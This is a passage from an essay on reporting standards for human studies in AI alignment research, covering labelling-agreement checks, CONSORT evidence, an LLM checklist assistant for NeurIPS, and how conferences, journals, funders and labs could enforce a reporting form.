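The labelling study has a slightly larger inconsistency. The labellers approved 30, 40 and 43 of the 100 outputs from one of the rival methods, so they must have disagreed about some of them. Adding up the unavoidable disagreements for all three methods gives a maximum kappa of 0.88, but Jin and colleagues report 0.90. One misprint could explain this, because 0.90 is possible if the 30 should be 39. The conclusion would be the same either way.

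The paper also reports enough about the AI judge for readers to work out how many errors it made. On alignment, GPT-4o approved 12 outputs that most labellers rejected, and rejected six that most of them approved. But readers can't tell whether those 12 approvals mostly went to ConVA, which would have inflated its lead in the automatic evaluation.

In a separate check, three labellers judged 98%, 99% and 95% of 200 training texts suitable. The paper calls this high consistency, but similar totals don't show that the labellers agreed on individual texts. They rejected about four, two and ten texts, which could all have been different.

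Disclosing the labellers' modest English was useful, because it lets readers put less weight on the fluency scores.

### Testing a claim with the template

Reviewers can test a claim by trying to fill in the sentence template from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* and noting any parts they can't complete. The table does this for one claim from each paper.

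| Part | "Alignment training yields normative value convergence" | ConVA makes a model express a chosen value more often |
|---|---|---|
| Population or task | Ten leading models answering dilemmas | Llama-2-7b-chat answering 100 questions |
| Treatment | Alignment training | ConVA |
| Estimate with interval | Correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between models, but no estimate of an effect | 34 percentage points (about 21 to 46) |
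| Outcome | How often a model chooses each value | Share of outputs that labellers judged to favour the intended value |
| Comparison | None | The better of two rival methods |
| Period | Missing | Missing |
| Limits | Other models and languages | Other models and labellers, and several values at once |

The first claim fails because the study didn't compare models with and without alignment training. The models may well have similar values, but the cause could be similar training text, or options so unequal in quality that any competent model would choose the same ones.

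The second claim passes if it is narrowed. A reviewer could write that, on these 100 questions, ConVA raised the share of outputs judged to favour the intended value by about 34 points over the better rival method. The interval is rough because it treats the two methods' outputs as independent and accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. But all three labellers ranked the methods in the same order, with ConVA at least 30 points ahead of both others.

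So the study with the less complete report supports its claim better. Reviewers should judge a report's completeness separately from how well the study supports its claim, because a reporting form measures only completeness.

A descriptive finding needs a shorter sentence, without a treatment or comparison. For the values study, the sentence could read, "Among 47 US-born adults on Prolific, average ratings of ten values correlated at 0.41 (about −0.30 to 0.83) with how often participants chose actions written to express them." This claim is much weaker than saying that people don't act on their values.

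### Whether reporting forms work

The longest record comes from medicine, where journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than others on 25 of 27 measures of reporting. But *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting*, which seems to use largely the same evidence as the review Hopewell and colleagues cite, found that only seven of those differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment (hiding upcoming assignments from the staff who enrol patients), which trials in endorsing journals reported 81% more often (95% interval 37% to 140%).

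The 27 measures also overlap. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), a summary of a systematic review on the same question, lists them as 22 checklist items, four details about blinding and a total score. A journal with generally careful authors would do well on most of them at once.

Reporting has improved over the decades, but it's hard to know how much of the improvement CONSORT caused. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* examined 21,041 trials. The share of CONSORT items reported rose from 27% in 1966–1990 to 34% in the 1990s and 57% in 2010–2024. Some of the rise may therefore have come before the first CONSORT statement in 1996.

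The gains were also uneven. Across the whole period, 96% of trial reports described the scientific background, which researchers would probably have included without a checklist. Only 16% described the allocation mechanism, and 2% described how to find the protocol.

Reporting has stopped improving in some fields. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* found that abstracts in leading dental journals followed about 40% of the CONSORT guidance for abstracts in every year from 2015 to 2023.

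There is less evidence from machine learning. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) let authors try an assistant built on GPT-4 before they submitted to NeurIPS. It compared their checklist answers with the paper and suggested improvements. Authors made 234 submissions to it, and 63 people completed surveys before and after using it. About 70% of them found it useful, and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist. The share who found it useful was about 20 percentage points lower than the share who had expected to.

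The assistant found fault with 8 to 13 of the 15 answers in every submission. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. In one case, the assistant wrongly inferred from a discussion of "interpretability" that a study had human subjects.

The clearest effect was on the checklists. When authors submitted a paper twice, they rewrote at least one justification in 39 of 40 cases, and over half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer about error bars from "no" to "yes". But the study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the papers improved. Goldberg and colleagues also found that an author could get considerably more lenient assessments from the assistant by using AI to rewrite the justifications. A reviewer who relies on such a tool should therefore have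 it check the paper itself, not the authors' account of it.

For company reports, only a baseline exists. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Of the standard's 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. On each report's best-reported test, o3's at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Claude's 11 of 23 and Gemini's 5 of 19.

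All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether the standard changes anything. The three scorers had all helped write STREAM, although they sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

The comparison does show how a small detail can alter a result. On a virology test, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% when they had to choose a single correct answer. When the test's developer later asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, but not that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

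Forms probably make authors disclose more, particularly when the information is simple and someone checks that it's there. There is little evidence that the forms make the research better.

### Objections to a standard form

The worry about box-ticking is well founded. Bo and colleagues coin the term "human-washing" for superficially including participants to make a study look valid, and they fear that human research could become another checklist requirement. A form can make this worse if readers take a completed row as evidence of quality. Asking for numbers that have to add up, as in item 9, makes it harder to give empty answers and helps readers find errors.

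Lack of time and money is a weaker objection to reporting a study than to running one. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, lack of time was the biggest barrier to human studies (2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4), followed by funding (2.3). One interviewee had planned a neuroscience study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper would cost under $1,000. Most of this burden comes from recruitment, equipment and ethics approval, and a team that has run its study already knows what it paid and which question it asked.

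Items that need new data, such as validating a scale or retesting participants, are the expensive ones. Navaie proposes scaling requirements to the stakes, with the fewest for exploratory work and the most for claims that will be used to justify deployment. Similarly, a small team could write "not done" for a retest, but a company that cites its study when deciding to release a model should have to do one.

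Few of a company's legitimate secrets concern participants. Revealing how many people took part or what they earned wouldn't help a competitor copy a model. The sensitive items are mostly the prompts, outputs and model settings, for which Navaie describes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A named committee would record why it withheld something and when it would reconsider. The STREAM comparison similarly recommends giving full details to an independent party, who can publicly confirm that the work followed good practice.

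It may also be too early for a standard. *Principles and Guidelines* describes itself as a starting point that still needs expert review and pilot testing, and cites open-science guidelines that took a decade to get from their 2015 version to their 2025 revision. The 20-item form suits studies that count or measure things, but its items on intervals and agreement are of little use for a study made up of ten long interviews about how a chatbot affected someone's marriage. Venues should let such studies follow a standard for qualitative research and should revise the form regularly. Requiring papers to define alignment is safer than imposing a single definition, because it leaves researchers free to disagree.

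Some AI safety researchers doubt the value of human studies altogether. In the same survey, participants rated how useful human and non-human methods would be for four risks. Technical researchers favoured human methods significantly less than sociotechnical researchers did. The estimates seem to imply that technical researchers still slightly preferred human methods for serious present-day risks, but not for distant, less serious ones.

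The 17 interviews help explain this. One interviewee called existing trials of people using AI "really methodologically poorly designed", and others pointed out that models change too quickly to test each version on people, or that simulation may suit very large populations better. The first complaint is a good reason for better reporting, since readers can't separate strong trials from weak ones without details, but better reporting doesn't make human studies faster. The interviewees volunteered and were probably more interested in human research than most of their colleagues, so the most sceptical views may be missing.

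### Who can enforce a form

Conferences reach the most alignment papers and can reject any submitted without a form. But they have little time to check the answers, and many reviewers have never run a human study. Conferences can easily make authors disclose simple facts, as NeurIPS seems to have done with participants' pay.

Journals have more time, and an editor can send a paper back until it reports the missing information. But endorsing a standard is, by itself, weak enforcement. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, more than 600 journals endorse CONSORT, usually in instructions to authors that may only recommend it. Goldacre and colleagues still found outcome switching in journals that endorse it.

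Funders can act before data collection, when researchers can still clarify a vague outcome or add a missing consent form. They can also pay for retests and data archiving, and withhold the last instalment of a grant until the reporting form is public. Their main limitation is that they have no leverage over companies that fund their own research.

Only laboratories can record everything as it happens, including the exclusions and abandoned pilots that outsiders never hear about. They also have the most to gain from leaving things out. One interviewee observed that AI companies have business incentives to make their models look robust. A laboratory's internal rule therefore helps with keeping records, but it is unconvincing as proof that nothing was left out.

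The most practical arrangement is for laboratories to fill in the form during the study, funders to require the first six items before recruitment, and conferences and journals to audit a random sample of papers. Navaie also recommends random checks. In his trial on eight alignment papers, scoring with his rubric was fairly consistent (kappa 0.79). Even if a conference audited only 10% of its papers with human participants, a laboratory that submitted ten would have a 65% chance of being audited at least once.
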